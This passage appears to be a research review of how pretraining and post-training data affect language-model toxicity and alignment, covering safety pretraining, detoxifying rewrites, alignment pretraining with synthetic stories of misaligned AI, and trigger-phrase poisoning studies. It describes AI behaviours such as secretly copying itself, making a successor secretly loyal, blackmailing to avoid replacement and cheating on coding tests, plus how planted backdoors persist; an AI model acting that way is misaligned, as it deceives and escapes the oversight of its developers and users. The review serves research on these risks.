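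Shang and colleagues then tried to give SmolLM2 the same robustness after pretraining. They had SmolLM2 write responses to prompts from the safety-pretraining data and trained it to bring its predictions at each token closer to SafeLM's. They combined this with the usual safety training. After arithmetic fine-tuning, the model's attack success rate was 5.16 percent, compared with 14.16 percent for safety training alone. When SmolLM2 instead learned from responses that SafeLM had written, the rate was 15.47 percent, no better than without SafeLM.

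This weakens the claim by Maini and colleagues that safety "cannot be bolted on". Training after pretraining can produce some of the durable effect if it corrects the model's own responses token by token. But the method still needs a safety-pretrained model as the teacher. A version whose teacher had only ordinary safety training relapsed to 15.82 percent.

*Beyond Safe Data*, by other researchers, argues that cleaning the data may not be enough, because models can combine harmless-looking knowledge into unsafe behaviour. Its experiments, also with 1.7-billion-parameter models, added short reflections to the corpus at regular intervals, each on the safety of the preceding text. This substantially reduced the success of attacks, including attacks by fine-tuning.

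### Rewriting hostile text on its own

Maini and colleagues combine rewriting with other methods. Trhlik and colleagues had tested rewriting separately in models trained from scratch, but only for its effect on stereotypes. Two other teams rewrote hostile language specifically, but both fine-tuned existing models on the result, so neither shows what a model trained only on the rewritten text would be like.

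In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind drew 100,000 post-and-reply pairs from the same collection of 4chan posts that Li and colleagues used. They asked Gemini Pro 1.5 to remove the toxic content and keep the rest. The mean Perspective API score fell from 0.19 to 0.13. Conversations that Gemini generated from scratch scored 0.14.

The starting score is surprisingly low. Papasavva and colleagues found that 37 percent of the posts score above 0.5 for toxicity, which alone would put the mean at 0.185 or higher. Jiang and colleagues scored several categories of abuse, so their mean may be lower because it includes rarer ones, such as threats.

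To check that the rewritten text was still informative, they had Gemini turn facts from the posts into quiz questions. A small Gemini model fine-tuned on the rewritten posts answered 92 percent of 5,000 questions correctly, more than it did before fine-tuning. Its replies also sounded more human, with Gemini Pro failing to recognise them as machine-written 31 percent of the time, up from about 4 percent. The team report no toxicity scores for the fine-tuned model's output, so the experiment shows that rewriting can clean a dataset and preserve facts, but not that it makes a model less toxic.

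Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, did measure the models' output. They rewrote a dataset of hate speech in three stages:

1. A prompt asks a 3-billion-parameter model to rewrite each text without the toxicity.
2. A smaller model, fine-tuned on the hate speech, predicts each next token in parallel. The method lowers the scores of tokens that this toxic model favours more than the rewriting model does.
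3. The rewriting model produces several versions, and the method keeps the one with the best balance of low toxicity and similar meaning.

The strength of the second stage depends on the distance δ between the two models' predictions:

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

If the models' predictions match, α is 0 and nothing changes. As their predictions diverge, α approaches 1, and the method penalises more tokens, each more heavily. The third stage scores each version as ½ × (1 − toxicity) + ½ × similarity. A version with a toxicity of 0.02 and a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.89, which is higher than the 0.85 for a version with a toxicity of 0.20 and a similarity of 0.90.

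Shao and colleagues fine-tuned four existing models on the rewritten texts and had them continue ToxiGen sentences 25 times each. The table gives the toxicity probability for the kinds of abuse that the rewritten data covered.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.13 |

GPT2-XL's chance of producing a toxic response in a single continuation fell from 3.1 to 0.8 percent, according to the rough conversion used for earlier experiments. The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 0.42 to 0.18, but 0.42 is the score of the best rival methods, not that of the untreated model. GPT2-XL improved from 0.40 to 0.19 on abuse of disabled people, which the rewritten data did not include.

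Most of the effect came from the second stage. When Shao and colleagues rewrote the texts with a prompt alone, GPT2-XL's toxicity probability fell only to 0.48. Adding the second stage lowered it to 0.26. Maini and colleagues relied on prompts, as did Trhlik and colleagues, so their rewritten text may have kept some hostility. But they used larger rewriting models, and Shao and colleagues found that the choice of method matters less as the rewriting model grows.

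Fine-tuning made the models' text worse. GPT2-XL's perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.5, and the proportion of distinct word pairs in its output fell by about half, which suggests that the output had become repetitive. Its accuracy on MMLU dropped by only one point. Shao and colleagues used the same classifier, Detoxify, to choose the rewritten versions and to score the models, so they may have selected for toxic text that Detoxify fails to detect.

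Shao and colleagues present the rewritten corpus as ready for pretraining, but they fine-tuned existing models on it. This is closer to the 2020 experiment in which Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on the least toxic web pages, which also lowered toxicity sharply, without any rewriting. Shao and colleagues do not report fine-tuning the same models on an equal amount of ordinary harmless text, which would show how much the rewriting contributed.

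Rewriting a whole corpus also takes a lot of computation. Jiang and colleagues estimate that it could take up to a third as much as training a model on the same data, because training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one with a model of the same size. By that ratio, writing 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model, as Maini and colleagues did, takes about a quarter as much computation as training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens, not counting the computation needed to read the originals. Maini and colleagues have released their rewritten text, so other developers can reuse it.

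## Adding and removing stories of misaligned AI: Tice and colleagues, 2026

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues tested whether a model pretrained on text about badly behaved AIs behaves like them. They changed only the text about AI, whereas Maini and colleagues changed how their corpus treated harmful subjects in general.

An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users would reject, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. Science fiction and safety research contain many descriptions of such AIs. An assistant's prompt often begins with words like "You are an AI assistant", and a model trained to predict text may then behave the way AIs usually do in its training data. Tice and colleagues call misalignment that arises this way self-fulfilling misalignment.

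Text about misaligned AI need not be toxic. A story about a courteous computer that secretly copies itself to another server contains no insults, and Perspective API would probably score it near 0 for toxicity. The experiment belongs beside the toxicity studies because it has the same design. The models are also four times the size of Maini and colleagues' models, and the team tested them again after full post-training.

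### Four corpora and a two-option test

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text. A further 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents followed, in a stage called midtraining. These included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so that the models would know the format of the test. The four corpora were:

- **Unfiltered:** ordinary text, including whatever it contains about AI.
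- **Filtered:** the same text without anything that a keyword blocklist flagged, which was 9.3 percent of the pretraining data and 7.9 percent of the midtraining data. Repeated text from the rest filled the gap.
- **Misaligned text added:** the unfiltered corpus plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes the harmful action.
- **Aligned text added:** the unfiltered corpus plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents in which the AI takes the right action.

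Language models wrote the synthetic documents in the style of news reports, research papers, lectures and film summaries.

For the test, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 questions based on publications about AI safety. In one of them, an AI designing its successor can make it share the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The model being tested picks one of two options, and the team asked every question in four wordings and with the options in both orders. For 2,671 of the questions, the synthetic documents described similar scenarios, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the team wrote no documents for them.

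The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. The last three columns show results after post-training, with two system prompts (standing instructions placed before the question). The longer one reads "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant."

| Corpus | Base, matched questions | Base, held-out questions | "AI assistant" prompt, matched | "Harmless" prompt, matched | "Harmless" prompt, held-out |
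|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 41.0 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 31.4 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Misaligned text added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Aligned text added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 12.4 | 9.3 | 7.1 |

In the base models, aligned text had by far the largest effect, and this effect also appeared on the held-out questions. Misaligned text raised the rate by 6 points on the matched questions and had no effect on the held-out ones.

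Random guessing would score 50 percent. The unfiltered base model scored close to that, and the order of the options affected its answers more than those of any other model. The model with added misaligned text scored 51 percent on the matched questions. The two models' answers could reflect a prediction that AIs behave badly about half the time, or near-random choices between the options. The fall in the score after filtering favours the first explanation, because removing text about AI should not otherwise make a model better at questions about AI.

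### Adding good examples and removing bad ones

Filtering lowered the base model's rate by 14 points on the matched questions, and adding aligned text lowered it by 36. Doing both lowered it to about 4 percent, but after post-training the combination was only slightly better than aligned text alone (7.3 percent versus 9.3 percent with the "harmless" prompt). O'Brien, a co-author, has since called the gain from filtering modest and said the team did not make filtering a central recommendation.

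The team's explanation is that the aligned documents often show an AI considering the harmful action, seeing its appeal and rejecting it. A model trained on the filtered corpus has read almost nothing about AIs in such situations. Its answers to a personality test support this. When the prompt told it that it was an AI, it scored closer to random guessing than the unfiltered model did, which made it appear more manipulative and callous. One reader of a draft of *Alignment Pretraining* worried that a model trained on filtered data would not know which actions people regard as misaligned, and could learn worse lessons if later training happened to reward such an action. The team replied that they did not expect to recommend filtering.

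The comparison between adding and removing is uneven, though. The team tailored the aligned documents to the test, with thousands of examples for each matched question, but made the blocklist deliberately crude. It removed any document that contained a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "transformer", or that paired a word for an intelligent machine with a word from one of several lists of suspect terms, which included "goals". The team wanted to catch all 230 examples of misaligned AI in a hand-labelled set, and accepted many false alarms to do so. For example, the blocklist removed a news item about a public meeting on military ethics. The fall from 45 to 31 percent therefore measures the effect of removing nearly all talk of AI, including neutral and favourable text, along with a good deal about science and software. It doesn't show what removing only the bad stories would do.

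A fairer comparison would add good examples that the team had not written around the questions. They tried two sets of fiction during midtraining. One consisted of classic novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind AI companion. The other followed a virtuous character known only by a newly invented token. Both did much worse than the targeted documents, although the first set had more tokens than the targeted text added in midtraining. Another reader of the draft thought this suggested that much of the main effect came from how closely the targeted documents matched the questions. The team replied that novels are mostly plot and scenery, with perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how the AI behaves as the targeted documents. Both explanations may be right, and both make the 36 points a poor guide to what more general positive writing about AI would achieve.

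The held-out questions only partly address the objection. No synthetic document described their scenarios, but the same model wrote the questions in the same format, and they cover the same dangers of deception and power-seeking.

Minder and colleagues provide separate evidence for the asymmetry. They trained models on first-person reflections and another model with the harmful documents (5.5 percent of the tokens) left out of the training loss. Every model trained on reflections resisted attempts to extract harmful answers better than that model did. The reflections commented on ordinary web pages and did not rehearse the test scenarios, so similarity to the test is a less likely explanation for this result. However, Minder and colleagues also wrote the fine-tuning answers in the style of the reflections.

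### After supervised fine-tuning and preference training

All four models then went through the same post-training, adapted from the recipe for the open model OLMo 3. They were trained on two passes through 2.15 million conversations, then with direct preference optimization (DPO) on roughly 260,000 pairs of answers (the paper also gives figures of 150,000 and 270,000). After this training, the unfiltered model with the "harmless" prompt still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model pretrained on added aligned text.

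This large difference remained after post-training, but the post-training hardly addressed the behaviour being measured. Its safety examples dealt mainly with toxic or dangerous requests from users, not with deception or power-seeking by the AI. The base models had all answered as an AI, so the closest comparison is with the plain "AI assistant" prompt. On that prompt, post-training lowered the unfiltered model's rate by less than 4 points and did not change the filtered model's. The model with added aligned text got 3 points worse, which Tice and colleagues attribute to the mismatch between the two kinds of safety data. The result shows that general post-training doesn't erase what a model has learned about AIs, but leaves open whether post-training aimed at the same behaviour would.

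Tice and colleagues also gave the matched questions to OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two released models with 7 billion parameters. With the "harmless" prompt, OLMo 2 chose the misaligned action 7.7 percent of the time and OLMo 3 chose it 13.3 percent of the time, about as rarely as the model pretrained on aligned text. Both OLMo models are far more capable in general, averaging around 65 percent on seven standard tests, compared with 45 to 49 percent for the team's own models. So a developer may be able to get similar scores on this test by ordinary means.

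Adding aligned text throughout training lowered that average from 49 to 45 percent, and the score on one test of physical common sense fell from 66 to 55. The scores of the model with added misaligned text fell almost as much, so the moral content of the documents is probably not the cause. Both models were also trained on their ordinary text in a different order from the unfiltered model, and the team could not tell how much that mattered because it trained each model only once.

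### Why more misaligned text led to a better model

Surprisingly, the model trained on the most text about misaligned AI ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered model (third row of the table), at 21 percent versus 34 percent on the matched questions and 15 percent versus 31 percent on the held-out ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure makes a behaviour easier to correct later, as Li and colleagues found for toxicity.

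The team's own checkpoints complicate this account. The model's rate of misaligned choices dropped substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, before any post-training and while its training data still contained misaligned stories at the same rate as before. The team call this unexpected and found no obvious error in their set-up. Midtraining was also the first time the models were trained on large numbers of multiple-choice questions, so part of the drop may have come from learning how to answer such questions.

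Tice and colleagues also trained models to test the effect of adding the synthetic text late. For some, they added it only during midtraining, the last 9 percent of base-model training. For others, they added it after midtraining, in an extra billion tokens of training, half of them synthetic. Each of these models was trained on about 500 million synthetic tokens, a tenth as many as the models in the first table.

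| Synthetic text | When the model read it | Base, matched | Base, held-out | Post-trained, matched | Post-trained, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Misaligned | Midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 38.0 |
| Misaligned | After midtraining | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |
| Aligned | Throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
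| Aligned | Midtraining only | 6.0 | 4.3 | 13.8 | 13.3 |
| Aligned | After midtraining | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

(The post-trained figures are for the "harmless" prompt.)

Here the misaligned stories clearly did harm. The base models chose the misaligned action 60 to 74 percent of the time, well above the rate expected from guessing, including on the held-out questions. This is much better evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment than the 51 percent in the main experiment. Some of the harm also outlasted post-training. On the matched questions, the late models stayed 6 to 11 points above the unfiltered model, depending on the system prompt, down from 22 to 29 points in the base models.

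The model given misaligned text throughout was trained on all of the midtraining-only model's data, plus another 5 billion tokens of misaligned stories during pretraining. It ended at 21 percent, compared with 42 percent for the midtraining-only model. Early exposure may have protected it from the late dose, but it also went through a separate pretraining run, whereas the midtraining-only model started from the unfiltered model's pretraining checkpoint. With one run of each, chance variation in that separate run could explain the whole difference. Pretraining a second copy with another random seed would test this, and would take around 20,000 GPU-hours (about $35,000).

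The models that read aligned text late changed the most as base models, but then lost more of that change. For the model that read it last, the rate rose from 0.9 to 9.4 percent, matching the model that had read ten times as much from the start. Reading aligned text throughout still gave slightly better results on the held-out questions. Tice and colleagues conclude that developers can get most of the benefit by adding aligned text to an existing base model, which is far cheaper than pretraining a new one.

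Minder and colleagues more firmly favour starting early. In their experiment, models trained on reflections from the beginning ranked truthfulness and justice highest in moral dilemmas. A model trained on the same reflections only at the end ranked learning and creativity highest, as did models never trained on them. Sam and colleagues report that earlier interventions also make safe and harmful text easier to separate in a model's activations. The disagreement with Tice and colleagues may come from differences in what the experiments tested. Late documents about a particular choice can teach a model that choice, while a general order of values may need longer to form.

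This experiment provides little evidence about how the effect changes with the amount of text about misaligned AI, because it tested only three levels: almost none, the natural amount, and the natural amount plus 1 percent. The natural amount is unknown, because most of what the blocklist removed was something else. The late models received the same number of synthetic tokens, but these made up half of the final billion tokens instead of about 1 percent of midtraining. This changed the base model's rate by only 6 to 8 points, and post-training removed the difference.

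### Further fine-tuning

The team also tested whether further fine-tuning would undo the effects of post-training, and the result changed between versions of the paper. The December 2025 draft of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that fine-tuning on about 120 million tokens of multiple-choice and Python questions undid much of the effect. The unfiltered model and one trained on stories of misaligned AI during midtraining returned to their base models' rates of misalignment. The February 2026 version used 728 million tokens of the same kinds of material and found no such return. Its post-training already included the multiple-choice data and a lot of Python, so further training on them was probably a mild test. Maini and colleagues saw a strong relapse, but their post-training had suppressed the unwanted behaviour almost completely, so more of it could return than here, where post-training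 had suppressed much less.

Earlier research had found that a model trained on a narrow kind of harmful answer can turn hostile or power-seeking on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on risky medical, financial and sporting advice. Every model became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining corpus gave consistent protection. After fine-tuning on the risky financial advice, even the model pretrained on aligned text recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

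*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a 2026 follow-up, confirms that alignment pretraining does not protect against emergent misalignment, which appeared in 6.6 to 7.3 percent of answers with or without it. Inoculation prompting, which explicitly asks for the bad behaviour in the fine-tuning prompt so that the model associates that behaviour with the request, cut the rate to 0.2 or 0.3 percent.

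### Tests under reinforcement learning

Tice and colleagues left out reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to train models in reasoning. Tomek Korbak, first author on the 2023 study of control tokens, and colleagues at OpenAI partly addressed this omission in March 2026 with *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* They took a base model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, and trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents, another on the same number of tokens of the misaligned documents, and a third on neither. All three copies then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, without any safety training.

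On the original two-option questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller and all three chose the aligned action far more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had. In conversations, the models trained on aligned and misaligned stories mostly scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the third model. The model trained on misaligned stories did best on a test of concern for human well-being, while the one trained on aligned stories did best on a test of whether a model would blackmail someone to avoid replacement. When the models acted as agents, for instance on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

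OpenAI suggests that any text about alignment, good or bad, may make the subject more prominent for the model and so help it learn good habits during reinforcement learning. That would also explain why the 6.9-billion-parameter model improved after reading misaligned stories throughout pretraining. However, the OpenAI experiment added the documents only between pretraining and post-training, and in smaller amounts. It shows that documents added this late have little effect on realistic behaviour after reinforcement learning, but it did not test adding them earlier.

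The wider evidence is mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites one study in which documents about a model's constitution improved its behaviour as an agent, and the gain persisted through reinforcement learning. It cites another in which such documents helped less when the model had to resist active pressure. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) may help explain why such documents can fall short. It used synthetic documents to teach a model that exploiting flaws in a training task is compatible with being aligned. The model professed this belief even in debate and under hostile prompting, but it still became misaligned when reinforcement learning taught it to exploit such flaws. Prompts that said the same thing during that training did protect it.

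Geodesic Research, which ran the original experiment, now says that alignment pretraining is not a "one-size-fits-all solution" and that replications have shown alignment deteriorating under reinforcement learning. It is moving from full pretraining runs to midtraining on larger open models. In one project, which Young summarises, the team midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents that describe AIs as misaligned only in a mode marked by a special token. This confined misalignment to that mode, much as control tokens had done for toxic text. Anthropic has developed a related method, which trains a model on documents explaining its intended principles before training it on examples of them.

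The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, which predates the experiment, argues that both kinds of post-training matter much more than pretraining. It cites Claude 4, which behaved like the helpful assistant it was trained to be and not like the Terminator. The OpenAI results fit that view better than the 25-point gap that Tice and colleagues found after SFT and DPO. But that gap is still evidence that pretraining continues to affect behavior in situations the post-training examples don't cover. No one has yet pretrained a model on these documents from the start and then put it through a full course of reinforcement learning.

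## How much pretrained behaviour survives fine-tuning: planted opinions, filtered knowledge and released models

None of the controlled experiments on toxicity tested whether hostile language returns when someone fine-tunes a finished assistant on harmless text. Maini and colleagues ran this test for harmful requests, and Tice and colleagues ran it for models pretrained on stories about AI. Studies of released models have tested for toxic language itself. They can show that it returns, but they can't link its return to the amount of toxic text in pretraining, because developers rarely disclose that amount.

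### Released models

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, gave 2,400 prompts to small open models from Google, Meta and Microsoft. Of these prompts, 1,000 were a random sample from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 came from that dataset's most severely toxic prompts, and 400 concerned race, gender, age or religion. The team generated up to 50 tokens per prompt, always choosing the most likely token, and counted the outputs that a hate-speech classifier scored above 0.5.

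They then fine-tuned each assistant for one pass through Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no deliberately toxic content, and tested it again. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small number of added weights.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
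| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

In Gemma-2-2B, instruction tuning lowered toxicity by 6.0 points, and training on Dolly then raised it by 5.4. A return to pretrained behaviour can't fully explain such increases, because Gemma-2B ended up well above its own base model in toxicity. Fine-tuning the base models on Dolly as well would have shown how much the new data contributed.

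Hawkins and colleagues also tested models that other people had fine-tuned and published. A version of Llama 2 meant to refuse less produced toxic text for 10 percent of prompts, but a similar version of Gemma-2-2B did so for only 0.8 percent. Making a model refuse less therefore doesn't always make it produce much toxic text, so results on harmful requests may not apply to toxic language.

More recent measurements, on models released in 2023 and 2024, show that instruction tuning leaves a lot of toxicity when the prompt is toxic. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, instruction tuning lowered the toxicity probability on toxic prompts from 98.75 to 62.79 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 99.50 to 79.26 percent for Mistral 7B. On non-toxic prompts, it fell from 20.33 to 2.58 percent for Llama and from 21.67 to 4.67 percent for Mistral. The paper describes toxicity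 probability as an average score, but the percentages are more likely to be shares of prompts, because Llama's average would then be 0.99, and an average can't exceed the expected maximum, which the paper gives as 0.84 for the same model.

*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports that 39.5 percent of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B's responses to ToxiGen prompts were toxic. Hawkins and colleagues had found 4.1 percent for the same model. Differences in classifiers and sampling methods may explain some of the gap, but how much toxicity appears to survive fine-tuning clearly depends on how hard the tester tries to provoke it.

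Developers now often train an assistant further to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with versions trained this way. They used 1,200 toxic prompts and scored only the final answers with Perspective API. The table gives expected toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100.

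| Model | Neutral system prompt | System prompt forbidding toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 17.7 | 13.5 |
| Further SFT on reasoning examples | 41.9 | 40.9 |
| Further reinforcement learning | 31.4 | 20.9 |
| Distillation from a stronger reasoning model | 20.3 | 13.8 |

The SFT models showed the largest effect, but it is hard to interpret because the training seems to have damaged them more generally. They refused 83 percent of simple moral questions, compared with less than 1 percent for the instruction-tuned models. The models trained by reinforcement learning refused 16 percent and kept most of their accuracy on those questions. Their rise in toxicity is therefore better evidence that training for one purpose can undo training for another.

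Kini and colleagues suggest that models get worse as they drift from the instruction-tuned version, with drift measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence. This measure predicts little about toxicity. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, reinforcement learning and distillation produced similar divergences (346 and 357 on neutral prompts), yet across all sizes distillation raised toxicity far less. Kini and colleagues also didn't measure whether the reasoning models had moved closer to the base model, as they would if pretrained behaviour were returning.

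### What preference training leaves in place

If harmless fine-tuning can bring hostility back, earlier training probably did not remove the hostility. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for what remained inside a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters.

In each layer of such a model, thousands of neurons add vectors to a running internal state, x. Neuron i adds

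σ(kᵢ · x) × vᵢ

Here kᵢ is the pattern the neuron responds to, vᵢ is the vector it adds, and σ is a function that keeps positive numbers largely unchanged and reduces negative ones to almost zero. The product kᵢ · x measures how well the current state matches the pattern. Some of the vectors make particular words more likely. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on about 560,000 labelled comments to find a direction associated with toxicity, then searched for neurons whose vectors pointed the same way. One of these vectors made words such as "idiots", "stupid" and "smug" more likely.

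DPO training on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations then lowered average toxicity on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the weights barely changed, and the toxic vectors stayed practically the same. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the model's internal state so that it no longer matched the patterns that activated those vectors.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the match kᵢ · x was 2 before DPO and is 0.2 afterwards. The neuron then adds about a tenth as much of the same toxic vector. Multiplying kᵢ by 10 would restore the match to 2 and bring the toxicity back. When Lee and colleagues multiplied kᵢ by 10 for only seven neurons, the model's toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO.

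In a follow-up, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Andrew Lee, found that this account was incomplete. They studied four models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their activity after DPO and changed nothing else. This reproduced 24 percent of DPO's effect in GPT-2 but only 3 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved away from the toxicity direction and the others moved towards it, for a modest net reduction.

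So a larger model probably has no small set of toxic neurons that someone could switch back on. But Yang and colleagues also found that DPO hardly changed the vectors, which supports the broader point that it leaves the model's means of producing toxic text in place. This is partly because DPO is designed to penalise large departures from the original model.

This evidence is directly about hostile language and helps explain relapse. It doesn't show that a cleaner corpus would prevent relapse, because neither team compared models pretrained on different amounts of toxic text. Li and colleagues applied DPO to such models but did not look for these neurons.

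### Planted text after SFT and DPO

In data poisoning research, experimenters deliberately plant text in a training corpus. They know how much text they planted and have a matching clean model for comparison, neither of which is available for the released models. For *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. For each poisoned model, 0.1 percent of the tokens taught one of four behaviours. All the models then went through SFT and DPO for helpfulness and safety.

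Three of the behaviours remained measurable:

- **Writing gibberish after a trigger phrase.** Some models did this for up to 100 percent of prompts, and the effect persisted even at a dose of 0.001 percent. Without the phrase, they behaved like clean models.
- **Repeating the private part of a prompt after a trigger phrase.** This worked better in larger models.
- **Preferring one product to another, or stating a false fact.** This needed no trigger phrase.

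The fourth behaviour was fulfilling harmful requests after a trigger phrase. The poisoned models did so no more often than clean ones, but this doesn't show that safety training removed the behaviour, because the models had never learned to do it reliably. Perhaps that is because it requires a coherent answer, and 0.1 percent of the corpus was too little to teach one.

The first two results are weak evidence about hostility. Ordinary post-training conversations don't contain the trigger phrase, so they don't teach the model to respond to it differently. The planted preferences are more like hostility because they affect answers to ordinary questions. But general post-training is also unlikely to cover which of two printers is better, whereas developers deliberately train assistants not to insult people. Hostility should therefore be easier to remove than these preferences were.

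Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, varied the amount of planted text and the size of the model. The planted text favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They tested whether each model assigned a higher probability to new statements favouring that company than to the same statements with the names swapped. A score of 50 percent means no preference. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used general chat and safety conversations without planted text, and the experiment didn't include direct preference optimisation (DPO).

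In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, about 14 percent of the planted text's effect survived SFT. The base model scored 52.5 percent without planted text and 71.5 percent with a dose of 0.1 percent, an effect of 19.0 points. After SFT, the scores were 51.3 and 54.0 percent, an effect of 2.6 points when calculated from unrounded scores. Dividing 2.6 by 19.0 gives the share that survived. The next table gives this share for every model size at the lowest and highest doses.

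| Parameters | Dose 0.001%: base effect | After SFT | Share left | Dose 0.1%: base effect | After SFT | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 3.0 | 1.8 | 60% | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150M | 4.7 | 3.1 | 66% | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260M | 6.5 | 4.2 | 65% | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709M | 11.1 | 1.5 | 14% | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3B | 11.2 | 2.3 | 21% | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The shares for the two largest models are imprecise. After SFT, the clean models' scores ranged from 51.3 to 56.5 across sizes, so an effect of one to three points is hard to tell from chance. The fall from 40 percent to under 15 percent is much better supported than the difference between 4 and 14 percent.

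SFT also erased most of the influence of the dose. In the 1.3-billion-parameter base model, doses of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 percent produced effects of 11.2, 18.7 and 19.0 points. After SFT the effects were 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6. The effect in the base model levelled off at a dose of 0.01 percent, while Longpre and colleagues saw toxic output keep falling as they removed large parts of the corpus. This difference is a reason to doubt that toxic text works the same way as planted opinions, in which case reducing it would make little difference to a finished assistant. A few documents can determine which of two companies a model favours because little else in the corpus bears on that, whereas every page in the corpus affects the model's tone.

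The format of the planted text also mattered. The results above are for text formatted as labelled dialogue. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels, the effect on the largest base model was about the same (18.2 points), but it disappeared after SFT (−0.3). Most toxic web text isn't labelled dialogue, so the unlabelled version is the better guide to whether hostility survives fine-tuning. In the smallest model, however, slightly more of the effect survived without labels (9.0 points) than with them (7.4).

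### Whether larger models hold on to more

The poisoning experiments disagree on whether fine-tuning removes more from larger models. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so their largest model was trained on 20 times as much text as their smallest. Size may therefore not be the cause of the trend they found. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens and saw no clear pattern with size, except in the repetition of private prompts. Planted preferences were still measurable in their 7-billion-parameter model after both SFT and DPO. The two teams also used different post-training data, which could matter as much as size.

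Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that larger models lose their fine-tuning more easily. They trained Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters either to write positive film reviews or to give safe answers, using 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and then trained them on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite behaviour. The larger the model, the faster the original behaviour declined at first, before levelling off. They found the same pattern in versions of one small model pretrained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, where more pretraining led to a faster initial decline.

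They explain this by treating a model as a compressor with limited room for several datasets. If it has to make room for a little new data, it loses most on the smallest dataset. In their theorem, the rates of loss are related, up to a constant factor, by

dγ₂/dl ≈ k × dγ₁/dl

where γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses the pretraining and fine-tuning data, l is the amount of new data relative to the fine-tuning data, and k is the size of the pretraining data divided by that of the fine-tuning data. With a trillion tokens of pretraining and a billion of fine-tuning, k is 1,000, so the fine-tuned behaviour would degrade roughly 1,000 times as fast as the pretrained behaviour.

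The formula is more useful as an intuition than as a forecast, because it describes a model trained on all three datasets together, while developers train on them one after another. The experiment also doesn't rule out that larger models simply learned the opposite behaviour faster, without any pull from pretraining, since the final examples taught it directly. Fine-tuning on unrelated text would have separated the two explanations. When Hawkins and colleagues did this, the two Gemma models, with about 2 billion parameters, relapsed more than the 8-billion-parameter Llama. This is only weak evidence against Ji and colleagues, because the models come from different developers.

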